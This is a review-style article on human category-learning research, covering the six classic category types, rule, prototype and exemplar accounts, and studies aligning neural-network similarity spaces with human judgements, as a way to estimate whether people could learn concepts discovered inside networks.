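# Human category learning as a measure of whether people could learn a machine's concepts

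## Categories, learning difficulty and the question about machine concepts

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. During training, the network comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently. Often people already make the same distinction, such as between photographs with and without a dog. Sometimes the network makes a distinction that people don't, and the researcher who finds it has no word for it. The researcher may want to know whether a person could learn to tell the two groups of inputs apart, and how long it would take.

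Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people learn invented categories, such as groups of cards with coloured shapes, dot patterns or cartoon animals. People learn some of these categories quickly, some slowly, and some hardly at all. If the structure of a category explains the difference, it might also predict how easily people could learn a distinction taken from a network. But almost all the evidence comes from invented categories, and applying it to networks is still largely inference.

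### Categories, features and machine concepts

A category is a set of items that someone or something treats alike. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen chair and an office chair, which look different but are both called chairs. Psychologists usually distinguish categories from concepts. *Categorization and Concepts* (Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho) uses "category" for the set of things in the world and "concept" for the idea in somebody's head. A person can have a concept without knowing the word for it. For example, many people know the small plastic tube at the end of a shoelace but have never heard the word "aglet".

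A feature is one property on which items differ. *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing* used invented animals with ten two-valued features (neck short or long, tail straight or curly, body spotted or striped, and so on), which allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different animals. An experimenter who draws the animals knows their features and can make sure that people notice them. Outside the laboratory, people are less certain to notice the relevant features. Lupyan points out that learners often have to learn the features as well as the categories. For example, a child may at first see the letter M as an arrangement of strokes and only later as a single shape.

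Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, define a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. This very broad definition includes both "the model refuses to answer" and "neuron 1383 fires". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal computations, use a stricter definition. They require a concept to be a distinct unit of information that can be identified again in other contexts, though it need not have a natural human description. They add that most research has studied concepts people readily understand, and that the rest remain underexplored. A workable definition between the two is a distinction that a network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

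People may not already have a machine's concept even when its label is familiar. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit, now known as the sentiment neuron, whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the unit carried a machine concept that overlaps with the human one but probably differs from it in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. If so, a person who relied on the ordinary notion of sentiment would agree with the unit much of the time but sometimes disagree without knowing why. They would still have to learn the machine's concept, and the ordinary notion might make that harder.

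### What a network feature is

Interpretability researchers also use "feature" to mean something inside the network. The term "network feature" distinguishes this meaning from the properties people see in an item.

The simplest network feature is a single unit, or neuron, which produces one number, its activation, for each input. Barez and colleagues would say that a neuron corresponds to the concept of blue if its activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and if forcing it up or down pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

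A concept may also be spread across many units. For an input *x*, the activations of a layer with *d* units form a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*x*), or a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, φ, one for each unit. The weighted sum φ·*h*(*x*) measures how strongly the direction is present. A single neuron is the special case in which only one unit has a nonzero weight.

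To find useful directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each entry in the dictionary is one sparse-autoencoder feature. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the layer has units, and training keeps nearly all the strengths α at zero for any given input. Researchers adopted the method largely because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to interpret.

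Recent work has reopened that judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse-autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This doesn't show how well a person would do with the same description, let alone with only examples.

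The choice between neurons and dictionary entries matters less for human learning than one might expect, because either way the researcher gets one number per input and has to pick a cut-off to turn the numbers into a category. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) did this with photographs of animals and objects that had scores on 49 dimensions. The experimenters chose one dimension for each of three groups of participants, split the images at the median, and had 91 people learn the resulting categories over 120 trials, with a new image each time. The dimensions came from human similarity judgements rather than a network's activations, which presumably made them easier to learn. Moving the cut-off changes which items belong to the category and may change how hard it is to learn.

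### The laboratory task and its measures

On each trial of the standard task, a person sees an item, guesses its category, and finds out whether the guess was right. Nobody tells the learner what separates the categories, so the first guesses are uninformed and any improvement has to come from the labelled examples. In *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization*, for instance, each item appeared for three seconds, participants pressed one key for category A and another for category B, and the feedback stayed on the screen for one second. A test without feedback often follows the training.

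Older experiments gave the learner more control. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, whose 1956 book prompted much of this research, showed people cards that varied in shape, colour, number and border. Participants picked the cards they wanted to ask about and heard whether each one fitted a hidden rule. The researchers scored them on how quickly they found the rule.

Researchers now use several measures of difficulty:

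- **Errors**, often counted in blocks of trials, so that one can see how fast they fall. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) plots human errors in blocks of 16 trials for the six types, the six basic ways of splitting eight simple items into two groups of four.
- **Trials to criterion**, the amount of practice a person needs to reach a fixed standard.
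- **The share of learners who succeed** within the time allowed.
- **Transfer**, or accuracy on items that did not appear in training.

In *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, people learning to sort images of embryos continued until they met a criterion of three blocks in a row with a *d*′ of at least 1.68. The statistic *d*′ measures how well someone separates two groups, regardless of any bias towards one answer. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who says "A" to 80% of the A items and 20% of the B items has a *d*′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68.

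The measures can give conflicting results. If half the participants learn a two-way category completely and the other half keep guessing, average accuracy is 75%, which describes none of them. The share of successful learners would show the split. Someone who memorises every training item makes no errors by the end of training but may still misclassify new items. Transfer therefore matters especially for machine concepts, because the network will apply its distinction to inputs the learner has never seen.

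Michael Posner and Steven Keele ran the classic transfer experiment in 1968. They placed nine dots on an invisible grid to make each original pattern, then shifted each dot a little at random to make distorted copies. Participants trained only on the copies. Goldstone and colleagues recount that participants then classified the originals, which they had never seen, better than they classified new distortions.

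### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists give different accounts of what a person learns from such training. On the rule account, the learner finds a condition for category membership, such as "white and square", and applies it to each item.

According to the prototype account, the learner forms a summary of each category and assigns a new item to the category whose summary it most resembles. The summary may consist of the most common values or of averages. Goldstone and colleagues illustrate the difference with four lizards whose tails measure 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. The most common length is 3 inches and the average is 4. The dot-pattern results fit the prototype account well, and Posner and Keele interpreted them that way.

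In the exemplar account, the learner stores individual members of a category rather than a summary, and compares a new item with all of them. An item can therefore join a category because it resembles a few remembered members, even when it is far from the average.

Each account gives a different reason why a category might be hard to learn. Its rule might be long, its average might be close to the other category's average, or many of its members might closely resemble members of the other category. The accounts can therefore give different predictions of how hard the same category is to learn.

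### Three claims that can fail separately

The proposal to use category-learning research as a yardstick for machine concepts rests on three claims.

*Difficulty depends on a category's structure.* Structure means how the members are distributed over the possible combinations of features, whatever the items are. Goldstone and colleagues report that people learn "white and square" more easily than "if white then square", which they learn more easily than "white if and only if square". All three rules use the same two features, so the difference must come from how each rule combines them. The number of combinations a rule accepts doesn't explain the order either. An item can be white or not and square or not, which gives four combinations. The easiest rule accepts one of these, the middle rule three and the hardest rule two. It would count against the claim if the order changed whenever experimenters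 changed their materials, say from geometric forms to faces.

*One can compute a category's difficulty beforehand.* This could be false even if structure governs difficulty. Several formulas might fit the categories that people have already learned but give different predictions for the next one. A formula might also need an input, such as how noticeable each feature is, that we can measure only by testing people.

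The least tested claim is that the computation carries over to concepts taken from networks. Experimenters choose a handful of features and try to make them equally noticeable. At least 30 studies have used the same structure, with five items in one category and four in the other, described by four two-valued features. Their materials include yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships. Goldstone and colleagues warn that there is no reason in advance to assume that results from such simplified categories hold for naturally occurring ones. Machine concepts differ even more from these categories, because they come without a list of features that people can see.

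*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) reports an early experiment in which people learned to sort images into two, three or four categories. The researchers derived the categories from how similar the images were in a network's internal features. Participants did better when the researchers had first transformed the network's similarities to bring them closer to human judgements. With older, hand-designed image features, participants did worse after the same transformation. So people can learn categories derived from a network, and how closely its similarities match theirs seems to affect how well they learn. But the experiment compared two sources of categories, which is much easier than predicting how hard a particular network feature will be to learn.

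### Recognising, stating and reasoning

"Learning a concept" can mean recognising its instances, stating its rule, or reasoning with it. Kim and colleagues propose a test of recognition in which the person predicts the concept's value on new examples and the experimenter compares the answers with the machine's. If nobody can query the machine for the right answer, they suggest checking whether the person gets better at a task that depends on the concept, such as winning chess games.

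People can recognize and use a concept without being able to state it. Native speakers, for example, produce grammatical sentences but struggle to explain the rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters example positions with the program's moves. The concepts were difficult to label without oversimplifying them; the closest description of one was dynamic manoeuvring across the whole board. The players nevertheless found the program's moves more often than they had before. They were four of the strongest players in the world, so the result is encouraging about what experts can learn but provides little evidence about other people.

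A person who can state a rule does not necessarily sort by it. In studies that Goldstone and colleagues review, people who knew a simple rule still did better on items they had seen often, and doctors diagnosed skin disorders more easily when a case resembled an earlier one, even in ways they knew were irrelevant.

Reasoning with a concept requires more than recognizing examples of it. Someone who learns that an animal is a dog can infer that it probably barks, has four legs and belongs to somebody. Laboratory categories support few such inferences, because their features are usually unrelated to one another and membership predicts almost nothing beyond the label. The standard measures of difficulty are therefore best suited to predicting whether people will recognize members of a category, and a low difficulty score is weak evidence that they could reason with the concept.

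All this concerns concepts people do not yet have. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts people already understand from those they could understand given the right explanation. Whether every machine concept belongs to the second group is disputed.

To estimate how hard a particular machine concept would be for people to learn, researchers first describe it in features that people perceive and decide whether people could put its rule into words. They then compute its difficulty from the length of the rule if there is one, and otherwise from the similarities among the items. Next, they check whether the features have names and how much a learner must hold in mind at once. Finally, they teach the category to people and compare the results with the prediction.

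## The six category types and their order of difficulty

Much of the evidence that a category's structure affects how hard it is to learn goes back to *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, a 1961 monograph by the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. They made eight items by combining three two-valued features in every possible way, and had people learn to sort the items into two categories of four. Every problem used the same kind of items, so any difference in difficulty had to come from how the items were grouped.

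If the features are shape, colour and size, a three-digit code can describe each item. The first digit gives the shape (0 for a square, 1 for a triangle), the second the colour (0 for black, 1 for white) and the third the size (0 for large, 1 for small). For example, 011 means a small white square.

There are 70 ways to choose four items for category A, leaving the other four for category B. Many of these differ only in which physical feature plays which role. Sorting by colour, for example, has the same structure as sorting by shape. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) explains that only six types remain if such relabellings count as the same problem.

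| Type | Category A in code | Category A in shapes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | all four squares |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | both black squares and both white triangles |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | large black square, small black square, large white square, small black triangle |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | large black square, small black square, large white square, large black triangle |
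| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | large black square, small black square, large white square, small white triangle |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | large black square, small white square, small black triangle, large white triangle |

### What a learner has to notice

In type I, the learner only has to notice that squares belong to A and triangles to B. Colour and size make no difference.

Type II depends on shape and colour together. Half of the squares and half of the black items are in A, so someone who looks at either feature alone does no better than guessing. The learner has to notice that black squares and white triangles belong to the same category, and that size is irrelevant. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or".

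In types III, IV and V, three of the four squares belong to A. The rule "squares are A" therefore gives the right answer for six of the eight items, and the learner has to deal with the other two separately. The three types differ in what else the learner can use:

- In type V, the small white square and the small white triangle have changed places. Colour and size are useless on their own, so shape is the only feature that gets six items right.
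- In type III, colour works as well as shape. There is also a tidier solution, which is to sort the large items by shape and the small ones by colour.
- In type IV, any of the three features gets six items right. All the members of A have at least two of the properties large, black and square, so a learner can also succeed by judging how much an item resembles the large black square.

Badham, Sanborn and Maylor (2017) point out in *Deficits in Category Learning in Older Adults* that types III and IV differ for people who never get beyond a one-feature rule. These people can reach 75% accuracy in type IV whichever feature they pick, but in type III one of the three features leaves them at 50%.

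In type VI, changing any single feature moves an item into the other category. Even knowing two features doesn't help, because one of the two black squares is in A and the other is in B. There is a rule for type VI, although most descriptions of the task say that people have to memorise all eight items. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, call it the odd-even rule. The learner remembers one item and its category. Items that differ from it in one or all three features belong to the other category, and items that differ in two belong to the same one.

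### The classic order and its replication

Shepard and his colleagues counted the errors people made before they reached a fixed standard. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. This order applies to people's first encounter with each type, since practice on earlier problems had more complicated effects.

The original study had only six participants. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) reports a replication with 120 students at Indiana University. Each student learned two of the six types, so each type had 40 learners. The items were squares and triangles, large or small, filled with solid or dotted lines. A student finished a problem after four consecutive error-free blocks of eight trials, or after 400 trials.

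| Type | Average error rate | Average trials to criterion |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0% | 44.0 |
| II | 3.2% | 85.4 |
| III | 6.1% | 121.6 |
| IV | 6.5% | 127.0 |
| V | 7.5% | 133.8 |
| VI | 14.3% | over 190 |

The error rates look low because they are averages over all 400 possible trials, and the researchers assumed that students who had finished would have made no more mistakes. The differences were much larger early in learning. On trials 17 to 32, the error rate was 2.5% for type I, 15.6% for type II, about 30% for types III to V, and 34.1% for type VI. The trial counts include the 32 correct answers that everyone needed to finish, so students took about 12 trials beyond the minimum for type I and about 160 for type VI.

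Statistical tests showed reliable differences in difficulty between type I and type II, between type II and the three middle types, and between the middle types and type VI, but not among types III, IV and V. The order was the same for the first and second problems a student learned, although students made fewer errors on the second. Within types III to V, students made the most errors on the exceptions. Researchers still test computer models against these error rates, for example in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025).

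Only six of the 240 attempts failed, four of them on type VI, so nearly everyone eventually learned even the hardest type. "Hardest" here means slowest to learn, at least for motivated students with eight items and up to 400 trials.

### Why type II should have been harder

The surprising part of the classic order is the position of type II. If people simply confuse items that look alike, a category should be easy when its members resemble one another and differ from the members of the other category. Four members make six pairs, and each pair differs in one, two or three features:

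| Type | Pairs differing in one feature | In two features | In three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| IV | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| III | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| V | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| II | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VI | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose that each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by the same fraction *s*, between 0 and 1. The total similarity within a category is then 3*s* + 3*s*² for type IV and 2*s* + 2*s*² + 2*s*³ for type II. Whatever the value of *s*, the totals decrease down the table, from type I to type VI. If similarity alone determined difficulty, type II would be harder than types III, IV and V.

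People in both the 1961 and the 1994 experiments found type II easier than types III to V. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learned which features to attend to. Someone who ignores size in type II no longer needs to distinguish the large black square from the small one, and so has only four items to learn instead of eight. Ignoring a feature does not work in types III to V, where all three matter. If this explanation is right, the advantage of type II should disappear when people can't attend to the features separately, or don't try to.

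### A second order

Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, collected cases in which type II was harder than types III to V. They describe a second order of difficulty, I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which matches the order by similarity.

One of the cases is the original prediction of Shepard and his colleagues. They had taught people a separate name for each item and used the mix-ups between items to predict how hard each type would be. Another is the experiment by Nosofsky and Palmeri, whose participants sorted colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people cannot easily attend to one at a time. Pape and colleagues also cite experiments with four rhesus monkeys and with children aged three, five and eight.

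Pape and colleagues call this the general order, and the classic one paradigm-specific, because the classic order has appeared only when adults learned to sort items with easily separated features. That fairly describes where type II has an advantage, but calling the other order general overstates the evidence for the complete order. The researchers who tested the monkeys averaged types III to V together. The children learned only types I to IV, and their performance on III and IV did not differ reliably. In both experiments type II was harder than the intermediate types it was compared with, but neither experiment confirmed the order of the rest. Even with the colours, the difference between types V and II was not statistically reliable.

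### When adults lose the advantage of type II

The classic order does not always hold, even for adults sorting simple shapes. In 2013, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues published a review of earlier results along with new experiments. According to Pape and colleagues, who include Kurtz, type II was no easier than types III to V unless the conditions encouraged people to form rules or attend to particular features. People were likely to find type II easier if their instructions told them to look for a rule, but not if the instructions were neutral. Kurtz and his colleagues also found that how easily people could name the feature values affected the difficulty of types II and IV, and could reverse their order.

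In the 2013 experiments, some people learned type II very quickly and others very slowly, with few in between. Moreton and Pertsova describe this as a split between solvers, who are close to perfect, and non-solvers, who are close to chance. The average for type II therefore depends heavily on how many people in the sample find the rule, and instructions to look for one presumably increase that number.

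*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports online experiments with a larger sample of adults from outside the university. In the first experiment on the six types, 228 people each learned one type, 38 per type. They learned type I about as fast as the Indiana students had, but took nearly twice as many blocks on almost all the other types. Their error rates for type II were closer to those for types III to V than in the laboratory. The researchers then varied the pay for people learning types II and IV, from $0.75 to $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50. Higher pay made people more willing to finish but had little effect on how fast they learned, and the two types remained about equally hard.

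For a final experiment with 200 new participants, the researchers switched to simple geometric figures and made everyone answer questions about the instructions before starting. The results for types I and IV came close to those from Indiana. Type II was still harder than it had been in Indiana, and error rates for it fell at about the same pace as for type IV. But 73.1% of type II learners reached the criterion, compared with 56.4% of type IV learners. The criterion was reached by all type I learners and 44.8% of type VI learners.

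The two measures can disagree because failure leads to more errors in type II than in type IV. A person who fails to find the type II rule may guess and make 50% errors, whereas a type IV learner who relies on one feature makes only 25% errors. If everyone who missed the criterion behaved this way, the average error rate late in training would be about 13% for type II and 11% for type IV, even though more people had mastered type II. This is only a possible explanation, since the researchers did not report what each unsuccessful learner did.

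The order of difficulty can also change with age. Badham and colleagues describe an earlier study in which young adults did better on type II than on type IV, while older adults did better on type IV. In their own experiment, they gave types I to IV to 48 young adults and 48 people aged 60 to 87, using the rule-seeking instructions from Kurtz's work. The older group's deficit was larger on some of the less complex categories than on more complex ones, which is hard to explain if a category's difficulty depends only on the complexity of its rule.

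### Predicting a feature instead of a category

In all these experiments, people learned to name an item's category. Morgan and Johansen compared this with feature inference, in which the learner sees an item's category and two of its features and has to predict the third. In type II, for example, a learner who knows that an item is black and belongs to A should answer that it is a square. The two tasks use the same eight items, so any difference in results comes from how people learn the category. Morgan and Johansen left out types III and IV because no feature in them can always be worked out from the category and the other two features.

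In the first experiment, 120 students at Cardiff University, 15 for each combination of type and task, spent 320 trials learning about drawings of rocket ships that differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size. Most learned type I, but many failed to learn the others, and only two of the 15 given type VI in the feature inference task exceeded 75% accuracy at the end. There was no reliable difference between types II and V in either task.

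About half of the students who learned type V by feature inference kept using a rule such as "ships in this category have wide wings", which was right for six of the eight items, despite repeated errors on the other two. Fewer students did this when they had to name the category. Morgan and Johansen suggest that seeing the category label encourages people to base their rule on it.

The researchers suspected that the features had been too hard to put into words, so they repeated the experiment with 416 students and ships that differed in stripe colour, cone shape and wing size. These students did better than the earlier ones, but types II and V were again about equally difficult in both tasks. Type I was still the easiest. Type VI was clearly harder than type V when students named the category, but only marginally harder under feature inference, mainly because students did better on type VI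 in that task than when naming categories. Of those who learned type VI, 21% clearly described the odd-even rule, so not all had relied on memorising the items.

### Which comparisons can serve as reference points

The difference between types I and VI is reliable. Adults found type I much easier than type VI in the Indiana experiments with shapes and with colours, in the online experiments, and in both of Morgan and Johansen's tasks. Type I was also easier than type II in all of them. The gap between type VI and the middle types is fairly reliable when people learn to name categories, but less so when they learn by predicting features.

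Either type II or type IV can be easier, depending on the instructions, the materials and the age of the learners, and the online results show that the choice of measure can matter even within one experiment. The order of types II and V is doubtful for similar reasons. The idea that structure governs difficulty therefore holds at the two ends of the scale, but in the middle, difficulty also depends on how people perceive the items and whether they are looking for a rule.

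The six types support only a rough prediction of how hard a machine concept will be to learn. If a concept can be described in three features that people see, and one of them determines every answer, a researcher can reasonably expect people to learn it faster than a concept in which changing any feature reverses the answer. Predicting that a concept with the structure of type II will be easier than one with the structure of type IV would require knowing more about the learners and the materials. Even the comparison between types I and VI predicts only which is easier, not by how much, because the number of trials varied so much between experiments. A researcher who wants a usable scale would do better to teach types I and VI with the same kind of images as the machine concept and see where the concept falls between them.

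Experiments with the six types also can't measure transfer to new items, because training uses all eight possible ones. People can master type VI by memorising those eight, which they couldn't do with every photograph or sentence a network might process.

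## Describing a network's concept in features people perceive

Every measure of a category's difficulty starts from a list of features. The length of a rule depends on which features it can include, and the similarity of two items depends on which features are compared. A researcher studying a concept found in a network has to supply that list before calculating any of these measures.

### One category in two descriptions

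Suppose each card in a set shows two squares side by side, each black or white. Category A contains the cards whose squares are the same color.

| Left square | Right square | Do they match? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | yes | A |
| white | white | yes | A |
| black | white | no | B |
| white | black | no | B |

Someone who describes the cards by the colours of the two squares needs both colours to classify a card, because using either one alone is no better than guessing. This is the "exclusive or" pattern of type II. If they instead describe the cards by whether the squares match, they need only that one feature, as in type I. The choice of features also changes how similar the cards are. The two cards in A are as different as possible when described by colour, because both colours differ, but they are the same when described by whether the squares match.

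A concept can also be simple in the listed features but complex in the features a person notices. "The left square is black" needs one feature if the list contains the colours of both squares. But suppose a person notices only whether the squares match and what colour the right one is. That person has to combine both features, because the left square is black if the squares match and the right one is black, or if they differ and the right one is white. Logic alone doesn't determine which description is basic, so to predict human learning, a researcher needs to know which features people use when they look at the cards.

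The numbers inside a network are unlikely to be the features people perceive. An image network receives a photograph as a list of pixel values, and nobody sees a photograph that way. The network's internal coordinates would also be a poor guide to difficulty, because any concept a researcher finds as a single neuron or direction is a one-feature category in those coordinates. Every such concept would therefore seem as easy to learn as type I.

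### Separable and integral dimensions

Listing the right features isn't enough, because people can't attend to every feature by itself. Psychologists call dimensions separable if they stay distinct in combination, as shape and colour do. Integral dimensions, such as the hue, brightness and saturation of a colour, merge into a whole. People can attend to one integral dimension to some degree, but much less efficiently than to a separable one.

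Nosofsky and Palmeri tested how this affects the six types by teaching them to 288 students at Indiana University, 48 per type, with eight colours instead of shapes. Each colour was purple-blue or purple, dark or light, and strongly or weakly saturated. The researchers varied which dimension played which role, and used the same stopping rule as the Indiana experiment with shapes.

From fewest errors to most, the order was I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Students made reliably fewer errors on types III and IV than on type II, although type II is easier than both in the classic order. One flaw in the colours was that the two hues looked more alike when saturation was weak, as another 34 students' similarity ratings of all 28 pairs showed. This flaw can't fully explain type II's difficulty, because type II was harder than type IV even when hue was the irrelevant dimension.

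Nosofsky and Palmeri explained the result with ALCOVE, an exemplar model in which the distance between items *i* and *j* is

*d*ᵢⱼ = √( Σₘ *w*ₘ(*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ)² ).

Here *x*ᵢₘ is the position of item *i* on dimension *m*, and *w*ₘ is the attention weight the learner gives to that dimension. Similarity falls exponentially with distance. To ignore the irrelevant dimension in type II, the learner sets its weight to zero.

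The researchers fitted the model to the average error rates for the six types in each of 25 blocks, leaving the speed at which attention shifts free to vary. With the best-fitting speed, which was zero, the model put all six types in the right order and accounted for 94.2% of the variance. This suggests that the students hardly learned to ignore any dimension of the colours.

The contrast with shapes comes from comparing separate experiments, and Nosofsky and Palmeri point out that students learned all six types more slowly with colours, so the colours may have been harder to tell apart. Still, a researcher describing a machine concept should not assume that an irrelevant dimension makes the task easier unless there is reason to think people can ignore it.

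### How experience changes the dimensions

The dimensions a person can use may also depend on what they have seen or heard before. Roark, Plaut and Holt (2020), in *A Neural Network Model of the Effect of Prior Experience with Regularities*, simulated how this could happen. They trained a small network to compress inputs that varied on two dimensions, *x* and *y*, into a middle layer of ten units and then reproduce them. In one version *x* and *y* were independent. In others they rose together, one fell as the other rose, or the inputs covered one dimension in more detail.

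The researchers then froze the middle layer and taught the network to sort 200 items into two categories. The categories always had the same shape, but the boundary between them could be vertical, horizontal or along either diagonal. After independent experience, the network learned all four problems about equally well.

After earlier inputs in which *x* and *y* rose together, the network did best when the boundary cut across the line of those inputs, separating low values of both dimensions from high ones. It did worst, at around chance, when the boundary ran along that line. Presumably the middle layer now recorded how far along the line an input lay and had lost most of the information about which side of the line it was on.

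The human evidence is weaker because nobody controlled the participants' prior experience. Roark and colleagues compared their simulations with earlier experiments, including one in which people sorted sounds by centre frequency (roughly, how high the sound is) and modulation frequency (how fast it fluctuates). People did well with one diagonal boundary and with the rule about modulation frequency, and worst with the other diagonal. People who heard the two properties as linked would show this pattern. Roark and colleagues propose a positive link, although their simulation results fit a negative one better.

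In another experiment, with categories defined by the duration of tones and the density of dots on a screen, both one-dimensional rules were easier to learn than both diagonal ones. This is plausible because people perceive the two dimensions through different senses. So a boundary that depends on one dimension in the experimenter's description may depend on more than one in the learner's perception, and the same is true of a boundary in a description of a machine's concept.

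### Fitting a network's space to human judgements

Nobody can write down all the features that matter in photographs, but researchers can start from a network's internal units and adjust how much each one counts until the network's similarities match people's similarity ratings. Joshua Peterson, Joshua Abbott and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2018). They collected 120 photographs in each of six domains, and more than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a domain from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a domain received ten ratings.

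If *f*ᵢₖ is the activation of unit *k* for image *i*, the unadjusted similarity of two images is the sum of *f*ᵢₖ*f*ⱼₖ over all units. The adjusted similarity gives each unit a weight:

*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ

The researchers fitted the weights to the human ratings by regression, penalizing large weights because the best network had 4,096 units in the layer they used. Like the attention weights in ALCOVE, these weights change how much each dimension counts without creating new dimensions. The table shows the share of variance in human ratings that the best network explained.

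| Images | Reliability of the ratings | Before weighting | After, on new images | After, on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The gains on new pairs are impressive, but the photographs in those pairs had also appeared in pairs used for the fitting. The gain was much smaller on entirely new photographs, which are the more relevant test for a machine concept because the researcher will usually want to describe images that nobody has rated.

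The weights also transferred poorly between domains. Weights fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variance for animals, compared with 58% for the unweighted network. Fitting one set of weights to all six domains together raised the variance explained from 30% to 60%.

The next experiment tested whether the weighting helped people learn. A clustering algorithm divided 120 new photographs per domain into two, three or four groups, based on either the weighted or the unweighted similarities. It did the same with older, hand-designed image features. This made 72 conditions with 40 people each, or 2,880 people.

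The groups from the weighted network were easier to learn. The advantage appeared early in training and was reliable but modest. Judging by the reported test statistics, the number of categories accounted for about 19 times as much variation in accuracy as the weighting did, and the domain for about 10 times as much. The design also favoured easy categories, because a clustering algorithm puts similar images together, while a network feature may group images that look quite different to people.

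### What later work has added

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger networks do not consistently match human judgements of similarity better, but that training on captioned images or on larger, more varied collections improves the match substantially.

Peterson and his colleagues noticed that the unweighted network didn't reproduce the broad groupings people make, and newer networks had the same problem. For *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out. When the images came from broadly different categories, the networks matched the majority choice on 36% to 57% of trials, compared with 33% for guessing. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

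To correct this, the researchers fitted one large network to human choices, used it to generate a large set of artificial judgements, and retrained other networks on them. Agreement rose to 66–69%, above the 62% agreement among the participants. The retrained networks were also more uncertain about images that people took longer to judge. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature* in November.

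A network that matches people's similarity judgements more closely doesn't necessarily predict their learning better. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* compared 86 networks with people's choices as they learned. Three earlier methods of making networks more human-like did not consistently improve predictions of those choices.

Results with photographs of rocks are more encouraging. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used models that accept images and text to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs. They then placed the rocks in an eight-dimensional space using multidimensional scaling, which puts similar items close together. With ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the positions correlated with human ones at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but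 at only 0.32 for red–green hue.

An exemplar model using this space explained 89.5% of the variance in how people classified 120 rocks into ten types, compared with 83.5% for a space built from human ratings. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which may explain the difference. When the researchers added five more rated dimensions and adjustable attention weights, the figures rose to 92.8% and 92.1%. The experiment measured which rocks people confuse, and a space that predicts confusions may not predict how long learning takes.

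A good fit also does not show that a network and people use the same dimensions. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices, allowing each new dimension to mix all of a network's units. The study then generated artificial choices from one fitted network at a time and checked whether that network predicted them best. The network that generated the choices was the best predictor in fewer than 80% of simulations even with 4.2 million training choices, and in fewer than half with 100,000.

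Flexible fitting can change a network's space so much that a boundary drawn in the new space no longer marks the original concept, though this matters less if the aim is only to predict human behaviour. It is safer to take the category labels from the original network and use the fitted space only to describe the items.

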